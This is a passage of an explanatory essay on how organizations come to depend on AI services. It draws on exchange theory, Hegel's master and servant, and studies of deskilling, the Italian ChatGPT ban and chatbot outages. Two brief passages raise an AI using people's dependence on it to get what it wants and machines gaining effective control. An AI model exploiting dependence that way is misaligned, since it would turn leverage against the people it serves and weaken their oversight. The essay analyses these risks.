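|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 and 20 | 60 and 40 |
| 10 | 55 and 45 | 50 and 50 |

By letting the planners go, the hospital loses 25 under the first prediction and 10 under the second. If the parties split the surplus, the hospital loses half a unit for every unit its fallback falls. If the fallback is an outside option, the hospital loses the full 10 as its fallback falls from 60 to 50, and any further decline doesn't change the deal.

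Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two predictions in *An Outside Option Experiment*. The prediction that an outside option matters only when the bargainer would otherwise leave performed well compared with the conventional method of splitting the surplus. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* calls the two rules "deal-me-out" and "split-the-difference". Deal-me-out has also come closest to the average result when people bargain without a set procedure, although they most often agree on an equal split.

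People also tend to underuse a strong disagreement point. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had participants earn their disagreement payoffs rather than be assigned them. About a quarter of the time, one bargainer's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total, like the hospital's original 60, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Participants still responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts. A hospital that loses its fallback might therefore lose less than 25, particularly if both sides think an equal split is fair. But that norm may have little effect when the hospital and the supplier can't agree on what the contract is worth.

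The right calculation for the hospital depends on what would happen during a dispute. If its planners could take over the rota as soon as a dispute began, the hospital would get 60 for as long as the dispute lasted, and 60 would be a disagreement point. If it could get 60 only by cancelling the contract and moving to a rival, 60 would be an outside option.

The outside-option principle doesn't protect a hospital that can't function during a dispute. Suppose the supplier suspends the service and the hospital, forced to postpone operations, gets −20 while the suspension lasts. The surplus is now 120, and splitting it evenly gives the hospital 40 and the supplier 60. An outside option of 10 doesn't improve the hospital's share, because the hospital would still rather take 40 than leave. A hospital negotiating with a supplier should therefore care at least as much about getting through a suspension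 as about its long-term alternatives.

### From the laboratory to a society

Molm defends the artificiality of laboratory experiments as an advantage for testing a theory, and it does let researchers change one person's alternatives while holding everything else constant. The results are harder to apply to a society because most experiments limit each person to one deal per round, and people in strong positions benefit because someone is always left out. An AI company, however, can sell the same software to thousands of hospitals at once. Unless computing capacity is scarce, it gains little from hospitals competing to be served, and its leverage comes mainly from how badly each hospital would manage without the software.

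The networks are also tiny. Neuhofer and colleagues note that the theories could often handle no more than about 12 people. A later method divides larger networks into ones small enough to analyse, but it seems to work only when the network has few connections. In a society, a nurse may depend on a hospital that depends on a software company, and the nurse takes no part in the negotiation that sets the terms.

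Outside the laboratory, strong parties can change the network. For example, a company can buy a competitor, and a state can ban one. In *A theory of coercion in social exchange*, Molm limits her theory to settings where people can neither change the structure nor avoid a partner's rewards and punishments. Weak parties also have options that laboratory participants did not, such as voting for a government that regulates prices. Participants who learned about the inequality moved towards fairer terms, but a hospital may never find out what its supplier charges other customers.

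Finally, the experimenter sets a participant's alternatives, and dealing with the same partner for an hour doesn't remove the others. The hospital's fallback, by contrast, fell from 60 to 10 because of staffing decisions it made while the contract was going well.

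## Hegel's master and servant

The hospital lost its fallback while it was giving the orders. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel described a similar pattern in a passage of his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), in which a master has complete command over a servant and comes to depend on the servant because of it. English translators also render Hegel's terms, *Herr* and *Knecht*, as lord and bondsman or master and slave. Emerson's theory starts from what two parties already want from each other, whereas Hegel starts from what a free person needs from anyone else at all and introduces power only as the argument develops.

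### How the master comes to need the servant

Hegel imagines two self-conscious beings who meet with no shared law or custom. Andy Blunden, in *Hegel and the Master-Servant Dialectic* (2007), takes them to stand for whole communities, since Hegel did not believe that a self-sufficient individual could exist. Each is certain of being free, but needs another self-conscious being to acknowledge its freedom before that certainty can be more than private. Hegel calls this acknowledgement recognition.

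Robert Brandom's lecture *The Allegory of Mastery* explains Hegel's idea of recognition with chess. A player can decide whom to count as a good player, but to be one, they need the respect of the players they count as good. If they respect anyone who can make legal moves, recognition will be easy to get but worth very little.

Hegel's two figures begin without respect for each other. On Brandom's account, each wants everything to be just as they take it to be, and two people cannot both have that. A predator that wins a carcass from a rival can simply eat it, but neither figure can get what they want unless the other gives way entirely. Each must also prove that freedom matters more to them than staying alive, which they can do only by risking their life, so they fight to the death.

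A death would defeat the purpose of the fight, because the dead can't recognise anyone. The fight can end in recognition only if one fighter realises, in terror, that life matters too much to lose. That fighter submits and becomes the servant, and the other becomes the master.

The master now puts the servant to work. Most things can't satisfy people's desires until someone has worked on them. Somebody has to plough a field, for example, before anybody can eat from it. Hegel's master leaves that work to the servant and enjoys the results.

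The master wanted independence but now gets things only through the servant's work. The master also wanted recognition, but it comes from someone whose judgement the master despises, so it is "one-sided and unequal". Brandom compares the master to a celebrity who looks down on the public whose admiration makes them famous. Both failures follow from winning the fight, so a more ruthless or more capable master would face them too.

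The servant, by contrast, moves towards independence. Terror has shaken everything the servant took for granted, and service requires them to put off their own wants day after day. Hegel describes labour as "desire restrained and checked". The master's enjoyment ends once something is consumed, but the things the servant makes last, and the servant can see their own mind at work in them. Hegel insists that fear is as necessary as labour. Someone who shapes things without ever having felt that terror gains only "a piece of cleverness", a skill of limited range, and a stubbornness that Hegel does not count as real freedom.

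The servant does not revolt, and the book moves on to Stoicism, an ancient philosophy which holds that even a person in chains can be free in thought. *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) likewise describes the servant's passage from dependence to freedom as incomplete, and the master is still in command at the end of it.

### What the reversal proves

Most readers agree that the master fails, but they disagree about what the failure shows. Joe Saunders (2025) compares several readings in *What's Wrong with the Master?*, including Stephen Houlgate's. Houlgate thinks the passage exposes an illusion, because the master claims unlimited independence but depends on the servant's work and recognition, and on having someone to dominate in the first place.

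In *Is Hegel's Master–Slave Dialectic a Refutation of Solipsism?* (2012), Robert Stern argues that Hegel's target is the belief that other people's freedom is an obstacle to one's own. The master acts on that belief and ends up with a kind of control that is worth nothing to him. Stern rejects Frederick Beiser's view that Hegel was trying to refute solipsism, the doctrine that only one's own mind is certain to exist.

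Alexandre Kojève, who lectured on the *Phenomenology* in Paris from 1933 to 1939, turned the passage into a theory of history. For Kojève, mastery is "an existential impasse" (quoted in Boucher 1998), because nobody in the master's world is fit to recognise the master. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève (1902—1968)*, he thought that the servant, by working, gains an active mastery of nature and with it the key to liberation. Jean Hyppolite went further in *Studies on Marx and Hegel* (1973), writing that the slave who works "ends by dominating the master". This sounds like Marx, and many people believe that Marx got it from Hegel. Arthur (1983) traces the belief to Jean-Paul Sartre, who never explained his basis for it, and suspects Kojève's influence.

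Brandom thinks the master mistakes power for authority. Authority in Brandom's sense comes with responsibility towards the people who acknowledge it, and the master claims all the authority but accepts none of the responsibility. Emerson's dean, who could make professors hand in their grades but not polish the dean's car, had roughly the kind of authority Brandom means.

Who has power over whom depends heavily on the reading. In Houlgate's and Stern's readings, the master is less independent than he supposed but may still be much the stronger party. In Brandom's, he might have all the power and lack only the right to it. Of these interpreters, only Kojève and Hyppolite expect servants to prevail, which is a prediction about history that the passage alone can't establish. Kojève adds that the servant must first overcome the fear of death and take up the struggle against the master.

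Stephen Cunniff, writing in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, gives dependence little role in the master's failure. He rejects both of the usual explanations, that the servant's recognition is worthless and that the master has a hidden dependence on the servant. He starts from Aristotle's description of a slave as a living tool. On his reading, the master's highest goal is complete control over such a tool, so the master places absolute value on a possession he also regards as a mere means. Cunniff compares him to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

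### A master who wants only the work

Saunders doubts that the master's dependence on the servant matters as much as it seems to. A passer-by who regularly throws litter into somebody's garden "depends" on the gardener, because without the garden there would be nowhere to throw it, but nobody would tell the gardener to take comfort from this. The master's dependence is trivial in the same way, since he needs a servant only to count as a master.

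Hegel has a good reply, which Saunders accepts. The master also depends materially on the servant, for food and for nearly all dealings with the physical world. But in a footnote Saunders asks what would happen if the servant stopped working. The master might waste away, or might be able to farm and just prefer not to. Under Emerson's definition, the answer determines how dependent the master is.

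The recognition half of the argument is more open to objection. Badiou (2017) asks what Hegel's account misses about slavery as it actually existed. Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer from Martinique, had already given one answer in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952). Fanon's master laughs at the slave's consciousness and wants work from the slave, not recognition, so worthless recognition can't disappoint him. Allen Wood, whom Saunders also cites, adds that domination increases a master's freedom in the ordinary sense, since it lets the master do more and removes obstacles.

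Hegel's defenders could answer that the passage comes early in a long book and deals with one immature form of self-consciousness. That is fair, but then it doesn't apply to a plantation owner who never sought recognition from slaves. Wood suggests a more ambitious reply, that people who want to dominate others have an inadequate conception of themselves as human beings. Saunders asks whether the inadequacy is metaphysical or moral. If it is metaphysical, a bully may be a poor example of a human being but still excel as a bully, and nothing yet gives the bully a reason to prefer being a good example of a human being. If it is moral, the objection to domination is simply that it is wrong, and doesn't depend on the claim that domination defeats itself.

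Masters who want recognition could get it from each other. Wood describes a privileged race, caste or class whose members respect one another as persons and treat everyone else as less than persons. Brandom's unhappy celebrity could befriend another celebrity who shares his contempt for the public. Hegel can reply that these masters aren't absolutely independent, since they need both their slaves and their peers. Saunders grants this, but points out that people can want to dominate others without wanting absolute independence.

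Jonny Thakkar, whose defence of Hegel Saunders discusses, concedes that masters with a circle of peers might feel perfectly secure. On his reading, Hegel claims that without mutual recognition the master can't *be* an authority over the slave, whatever the master feels. A Hegelian would then have to show why anyone should value that kind of authority more than plain control. Saunders agrees, and thinks this takes the argument away from self-defeat and back to morality.

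These objections weaken Hegel's ethics more than the point about dependence. Fanon's master no longer seeks recognition and wants the work even more. Masters may get esteem from one another, but they still depend on servants for labor.

### A machine in the servant's place

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applied the passage to automation in *The tragedy of the master* (2015). Responding to old warnings that robots will enslave humanity, he argued that the main problem is that people remain masters. In his view, automation could make them "vulnerable, alienated, and automated masters" who depend on the technology and deal with the world at a distance.

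Coeckelbergh uses "work" only for mixing one's labour with nature, so monitoring an automated system does not by itself count as work. Repairing the system does, and it involves know-how that monitoring does not. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot is an intermediate case, still performing much of the action but depending heavily on the equipment. By this standard, a hospital coordinator who approves the scheduler's rota every Monday has already become a master, while one who still builds one ward's rota by hand has not fully become one.

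Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, uses Kojève's reading to argue that AI is turning people into "enslaved masters", who choose goals but have no means of their own to reach them. He says people may become dependent in two ways. They may lose a skill because AI takes over the job, or AI may do something no person could ever do, such as process an enormous body of data. In the second case, people depend on the AI from the start without having lost a skill. Green's conclusion that the master is "effectively enslaved" goes further than his argument supports, since people can need a thing without having to obey it.

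Hegel's account of the master's reliance on another's work applies fairly easily to software. The managers receive a finished rota, much as Hegel's master receives a prepared meal, and leave the scheduler to resolve clashes between sick leave, training days and night shifts. Whoever does the work also gains the skill, but Hegel's passage doesn't say that the master forgets how to do it. Writers on automation added that claim, and experiments are needed to establish how quickly people forget.

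With software, the servant is also harder to identify. The system may improve as it runs, and the provider's engineers may learn more about the hospital's wards than its managers know. *Recasting the Master-Slave Dialectic*, a 2025 conference talk, examines how far the experience of data workers who help make generative AI safe for its users resembles the servant's. It also questions whether the oppressed have to reach freedom through total obedience, as Hegel's servant does. In Hegel's account, one servant does the work, gains the skill and might one day refuse, but in an AI service three different parties may fill these roles.

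Recognition is much harder to transfer, because people don't buy a scheduling system to gain its recognition. Nolen Gertz has argued that the other party in Hegel's encounter only needs to *appear* conscious. His best example is the American soldiers in Iraq who treated bomb-disposal robots as "buddies" and were ready to risk their lives to save one. Natalia Juchniewicz, in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of "the Technological Other"* (2024), accepts this as a starting point but finds it hard to sustain, since Hegel's struggle requires two parties who can die. She proposes a one-way recognition, in which people regard a machine as deserving some care even though the machine is unaware of it. That may describe the soldiers well, but they give recognition, whereas Hegel's master wanted to receive it.

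The hospital's scheduler never fought for its freedom or submitted out of terror. Hegel's dismissive phrase about a cleverness that works within a certain range describes it fairly well. Because it feels no fear and has no awareness of itself in what it makes, it can't change as Hegel's servant does. The passage gives no basis for deciding the separate question of whether some AI system could come to want things for itself and use people's need for it to get them.

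Coeckelbergh also questions the talk of slavery and objects to the comparison's assumptions about how people relate to technology, though he thinks it usefully draws attention to relations among people, including who gains power from automation and who loses a job. *Beyond the Command* (2021) objects more strongly that designing robots to be totally subservient invokes the history of slavery and colonialism and makes such relationships look legitimate. These are good reasons to be careful with the vocabulary, but changing it doesn't reduce the dependence. Whether hospital staff think of their scheduler as a colleague or a spreadsheet, they would have just as much trouble running the wards without it.

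Some people who use AI every day find that the parable fits. In the essay *On Prompting and Prompts* (2026), Jacob Potash describes quickly coming to depend on AI to check drafts, forms and decisions. He calls the AI docile by design, yet writes, "I have lost control, and I don't know who is in charge." The possibility that nobody is in charge doesn't arise in Hegel's story, where only the master or the servant could be.

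### Needing the servant is not yet obeying the servant

Hegel's master gives up his own alternatives, which is a possibility that Emerson's theory lacks. In Emerson's theory, weaker parties have to form a coalition to take away the stronger party's alternatives. Before the fight, the master got food by his own labour. He hands tasks to the servant because he has the power to, and each one makes it less practical for him to live that way again. Giving orders can therefore make the master more dependent on the servant, even if the servant only obeys.

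Suppose, using invented numbers as Emerson does, that the master's dependence on the servant is at first 2, and that the servant, whose life is in the master's hands, depends on the master by 9. The master's advantage is 7. After some years of being waited on, the master depends on the servant by 8. The advantage has shrunk to 1 and the relation is far more cohesive, but the master still has more power. For the servant to gain the advantage, the master's dependence would have to rise above 9, or the servant would have to become less afraid, so that the servant's dependence fell below 8. The word "reversal" obscures the difference between reducing the master's advantage and transferring it to the servant.

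Hegel also leaves out alternatives. His story has only two people in it, so the servant is irreplaceable because there is no other servant. A landowner with a hundred servants may be helpless if they all left but hardly notice the loss of one. The servants then have leverage only if they can act together, as in the coalitions Emerson describes, and the landowner has a strong reason to prevent that. Masters who recognise one another can also form a coalition. They might lend each other workers during a strike, or return those who run away.

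Even an irreplaceable servant has leverage only if they can stop working. Hegel's servant chose obedience over the risk of death, and refusing to work would mean taking that risk again. Kojève recognized this when he made overcoming fear a condition of liberation. In Hegel's own text, the servant gains a changed understanding of themselves and lasting evidence of what they can do, but Hegel doesn't explain how they could refuse an order and survive.

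The hospital's managers are in something like the master's position towards the scheduler, which cannot refuse them anything. The provider can refuse them, because it never submitted to the hospital, has other customers, and can switch the service off at little risk to itself.

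## How using AI turns into depending on it

In Emerson's terms, the hospital comes to depend more on its AI scheduler if it wants the service more or if its other ways of producing a rota become fewer or worse. Most steps from optional use to dependence worsen the alternatives, and an organization can take them without wanting the service any more than it did at the start.

### Why people want more of it

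The plainest reason to want an AI tool is that it works. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI device that helps spot adenomas raised detection rates for doctors at every skill level.

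People may also keep wanting a tool after it fails them. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. One business owner had asked a chatbot for an investor presentation and found out ten hours before the meeting that it couldn't produce one. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had made her more capable overall. A medical student got investment advice containing an invented figure and laughed it off, saying he had never trusted the chatbot. He still uses it every day, though he hardly relies on it by Pettit's definition.

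The participants who reported the largest gains tended to have unpredictable lives and little support from other people. Having the least to fall back on may be part of why they wanted the chatbot most. Several of the researchers work at Google, which has its own chatbot. The researchers recruited only people who already used AI daily, so the study can't show how many people try a chatbot and give up.

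### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI detection tool at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool. In the three months before it arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

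The study didn't randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else may explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The study also lacks data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because faster withdrawal could lower detection. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change. The falls were largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean.

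A Japanese study found no such decline in detection without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived did even better. The study was larger and longer than the Polish one, but both were observational.

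A letter about the Japanese results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas and detected invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate, which both studies used, is a doubtful measure of the skill that matters.

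It therefore remains unclear whether AI made the Polish doctors worse. If it did, the cause looks more like reduced attention than lost knowledge, because the doctors had decades of practice and their performance fell within three months. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated. Attention might recover quickly once the tool is taken away. If so, the doctors would be less dependent on AI, because losing it does much less harm when skills return in a week than when they take ten years to rebuild.

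A tool can also come to look more useful without improving, and this may have happened at the Polish centres. Before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the months after, they found them in 25.3% of patients when they used AI and 22.4% when they didn't. A manager who compared only the two later rates would credit the tool with 2.9 points, though the centres may have gained nothing overall. If loss of skill explains these numbers, the centres came to need the tool more only because their doctors got worse at working without it, just as the hospital came to depend more on its supplier when its fallback fell from 60 to 10.

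### Skills that people never acquire

An organization can also lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, if experienced people retire and their successors never learn it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI affects learning in a randomized trial. The researchers gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

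Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check AI-written code.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write all their code averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and took only two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

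Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more. The AI group scored lower on average at every level of experience. The trial is therefore better evidence about anyone learning something new than about junior staff in particular. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would know a year later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that write code on their own, because programmers wouldn't have to think about how to phrase a question.

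In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second, despite an explicit warning. They may only have wanted to finish a paid task quickly, but trainees in a busy office have the same motive.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the second, participants worked on fractions, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems. People who had used AI solved 71% of those problems, against 77% for the control group. The effect is small, but the session lasted only about 15 minutes. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints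 did about as well as the control group.

Adults who could already do fractions are unlikely to have forgotten how in 15 minutes, so some of the effect probably comes from reduced effort. In the first experiment, people who had lost access to the assistant skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% in the control group. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance.

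Employers may not notice when someone has failed to learn. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied how much it cost participants to ask an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Their results with AI also led to overestimates of how well they would do alone. A manager who judges trainee planners by the rotas they produce with the scheduler could likewise overestimate how well they would plan without it.

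Practice with AI doesn't always hold people back. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, stronger signs of AI use in their practice records went with slower improvement. This didn't hold for users linked to two elite contests. Among newer programmers who reached one of those contests, a shift towards AI use went with better performance without it. The paper's explanation is that contests that ban AI select people who use it to learn and screen out those who use it to avoid practice. The hospital has no contest that screens its planners in this way.

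Evidence on whole professions is limited. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) attributes this to the data on AI adoption, which mostly cover how people use skills they already have and hardly cover whether the next generation is acquiring them. The paper does not claim that AI has been shown to erode learning on a large scale.

### Staff, records and procedures

Besides skilled staff, the hospital needed a post with time set aside for planning shifts, records that people could read without the scheduler, and procedures such as a phone list for filling a shift at six in the morning and an agreed rule about who works at Christmas. These all cost money to maintain and seem to produce nothing while the AI service is working, so cutting them looks like a saving.

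These cuts reduce the hospital's alternatives even if everybody's skills stay intact. Some are much easier to undo than others. The hospital could renew a software licence in weeks, but it can train new planners only if someone still knows how to plan. The retired coordinator could teach a successor, though only for a few years, and less effectively if the old rotas are no longer readable. This is an inference, because the experiments on skill test individuals, and the best tests of an organization come from outages and bans.

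### Memory that stays with the provider

Once the hospital loses its planners, it depends on AI scheduling, but not on any particular company. It can become tied to one provider because of what that provider's system has learned about the hospital.

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* distinguishes the memory an AI system keeps in stored records, such as logs and user profiles, from the knowledge encoded in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A contract can require the provider to hand over the records, but knowledge in the weights is much harder to transfer. If the scheduler has learned that one ward runs short every Monday after a home football match, there may be no file containing that fact for the hospital to take if it changes providers.

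The paper argues that dependence deepens when people can't take their history with them if they leave, when one system covers many parts of their lives, and when they come to believe that they couldn't manage alone. People who believe this may never try an alternative, even when they have a workable one. The paper predicts that this learned dependence will be strongest among people who start with little confidence in their abilities. It also predicts that the difficulty of leaving will concentrate customers among the leading firms, though less so where people have strong rights to move their data.

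These propositions are all untested, and the paper contains no data of its own. Researchers could test the last one by comparing how many customers change provider before and after a law gives them the right to take their histories with them. Better AI might also weaken this kind of lock-in, because a new system could read ten years of old rotas and work out much of what the previous one had learned. But the hospital would need to have those rotas in a usable form, and in the example it doesn't.

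### Keeping up with competitors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a process called "self-reinforcing dependence". Companies that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that refuse. At first the AI writes emails and handles administration, and later it runs projects, departments and supply chains. Each step saves time or money, so people can surrender authority without wanting to. Once AI-managed companies set the pace, their competitors need more AI to keep up, and business becomes too fast and complex for people to follow. People then lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off would destroy their livelihoods.

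Competition affects both of Emerson's variables. It raises the value of AI to each company, because going without AI now means losing customers, and it makes the human alternative worse even if people do the work as well as before. If neighbouring hospitals started using AI to book agency nurses within seconds of a shift falling vacant, a skilled coordinator who fills shifts by telephone would find the nurses already booked.

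Hendrycks and colleagues present an argument here but no measurements. The argument depends on AI giving its users a real advantage and on competitors being able to punish anyone who goes without it. A public hospital whose patients have nowhere else to go faces much less of this pressure than an airline or a bank. Like Kaczynski, they also conclude that machines would end up with effective control, which would require more than dependence.

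### Tools that people give up, and organizations that change slowly

People do abandon AI tools that disappoint them. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a detection device for three months. Its doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the device and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* reports a randomized trial in German practices, where a similar tool gave experienced doctors no measurable advantage.

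The Stanford unit was in a good position to judge the device, because its doctors could still work well without it. The business owner with the failed presentation kept her chatbot, perhaps because she had come to use it for so much else. Giving up a disappointing tool is probably easiest in the first few months. After that, a comparison like the one in Poland could make even a mediocre tool look worth keeping.

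Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a broader reason to doubt that dependence will grow quickly. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast AI's capabilities improve. They contrast this with the view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. If they are right, the process that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would move only as fast as organizations can buy AI systems, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and a hospital would have years to notice that it was running out of planners.

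Their article announces a new research organization and states its worldview, so it doesn't measure the pace of change either. They hope to collect evidence on how fast AI spreads and what holds it back.

Slow change would not prevent dependence either. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and a modern hospital would struggle to run without either. An organization that is slow to adopt AI is likely to be slow to give it up too. If a hospital needs five years to move all its wards to AI scheduling, it could easily need another five to move them back, and it would first have to relearn how the old rota worked.

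## Measuring dependence by what happens when AI is withdrawn

A hospital's dependence on a service, like an individual's, is better measured by what it would lose if the service stopped, and for how long. Frequent use is a poor measure. A hospital may depend more on a service it uses twice a year, for a compulsory report that nobody else can produce, than on one it uses every shift but could replace next week.

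Heavy use of a tool doesn't prove that it helps. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). Taken at face value, this result means that losing the tools would have saved them time.

Counts of activity can mislead even when a tool helps. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Three generations of AI coding tools together raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50%. If taking the tools away reversed these gains, commits would fall by 64% and projects by a third.

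### The cost of breaking a relation

In *Interdependence and power*, Baldwin (1980) traces two meanings of "dependence" back several centuries. In one, a thing depends on whatever affects it. In the other, people depend on whatever they would find hard to do without. He prefers the second meaning. To check whether the public shares it, he suggests asking people whether they would feel dependent on any one drugstore if they lived within walking distance of ten, and then whether they would feel dependent on the only drugstore within fifty miles. They might buy the same medicines in both cases.

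By costs he means opportunity costs, which compare keeping a relation with the best available alternative. He credits the economist Albert Hirschman with the clearest statement of the idea, that a country's gain from trade equals its loss if trade stopped. This matches the calculation for the hospital contract, where dependence was the value of the deal minus the value of the fallback. People can therefore depend on something they dislike. Nurses and managers might all hate the scheduler, but the hospital would still depend on it if every alternative were worse.

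The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye drew a related distinction between sensitivity, the loss people suffer before they change what they do, and vulnerability, the loss that remains after they have adjusted. Baldwin thinks that only vulnerability should be called dependence, and compares the difference to that between a drunk and an alcoholic.

He also quotes a warning from the economist Richard Cooper that the two can move in opposite directions. Trade may react strongly to a small price change because buyers can easily switch to something else. A hospital that drops its supplier over a 2% price rise is very sensitive to price but hardly dependent on the supplier. A sudden fall in a provider's traffic may likewise show that its customers can easily switch.

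### A sharp loss and a lasting one

Suppose a hospital uses one AI service to write up doctors' notes and another to plan its rotas. If the notes service stops, doctors have to type their own notes and see fewer patients, so the hospital loses 40 units a day until a rival's service is running five days later. If the rota service stops, managers can put together a rota by hand and the hospital loses only 5 units a day, but the loss continues for the two years it takes to train new planners.

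| Time since the service stopped | Total loss without the notes service | Total loss without the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40 | 5 |
| 5 days | 200 | 25 |
| 40 days | 200 | 200 |
| 2 years | 200 | 3,650 |

The hospital is more sensitive to losing the notes service and more vulnerable to losing the scheduler. In a negotiation over a long contract, the scheduler's provider has more leverage, because the hospital would give up as much as 3,650 to keep the scheduler but at most 200 to keep the notes service. The notes provider also has only five days to win a concession, because after that it has lost the customer.

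A sharp loss gives more leverage when the deadline is short. A threat to suspend the notes service for one day is worth up to 40, while the same threat from the scheduler's provider is worth 5. The hospital also has to survive the five days before the rival's service arrives. With reserves of only 100, it would run out of money halfway through the third day.

An observer who stopped counting before day 40 would conclude that the hospital depended more on the notes service. Almost all the evidence on real withdrawals of AI covers less than 40 days.

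### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban late that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, using data on more than 8,000 GitHub users. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half (1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%) in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

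Kreitmeir and Raschky revised this finding when they replaced the first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which analyzes more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, but Italian users became less likely to close "issues" (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, though this effect then shrank, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

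Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in early 2023 often produced code with errors that beginners couldn't recognize, though they admit that the tool may just have been a distraction. They counted anyone who had opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, a rough measure because a veteran programmer can open a new account.

*Beyond Code* (2025) instead finds that Italian users' productivity fell 8.7% immediately after the same ban. It also notes that such averages include people who got around the ban, so the effect on those who lost access was probably larger. Many people did try to get around it, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location.

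The estimates disagree about whether output fell at all, so the ban is poor evidence for any particular figure. Programmers could also still use most alternatives, including GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. ChatGPT was only four months old, so probably few people had forgotten how to program because of it, and few employers had cut staff because they expected it to do the work. A ban today would affect people who have had years to adapt to AI.

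### ChatGPT outages and the stock market

Outages are useful natural experiments because they happen without warning and for reasons largely unrelated to the people they affect. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used them to test whether investors rely on ChatGPT in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, describes eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. They lasted from 18 minutes to four hours and averaged about two hours.

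Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level, but only about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, and larger among professional investors than among private ones. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He looked only at private investors, in five-minute intervals, and found that their trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages. A placebo test showed no significant effect.

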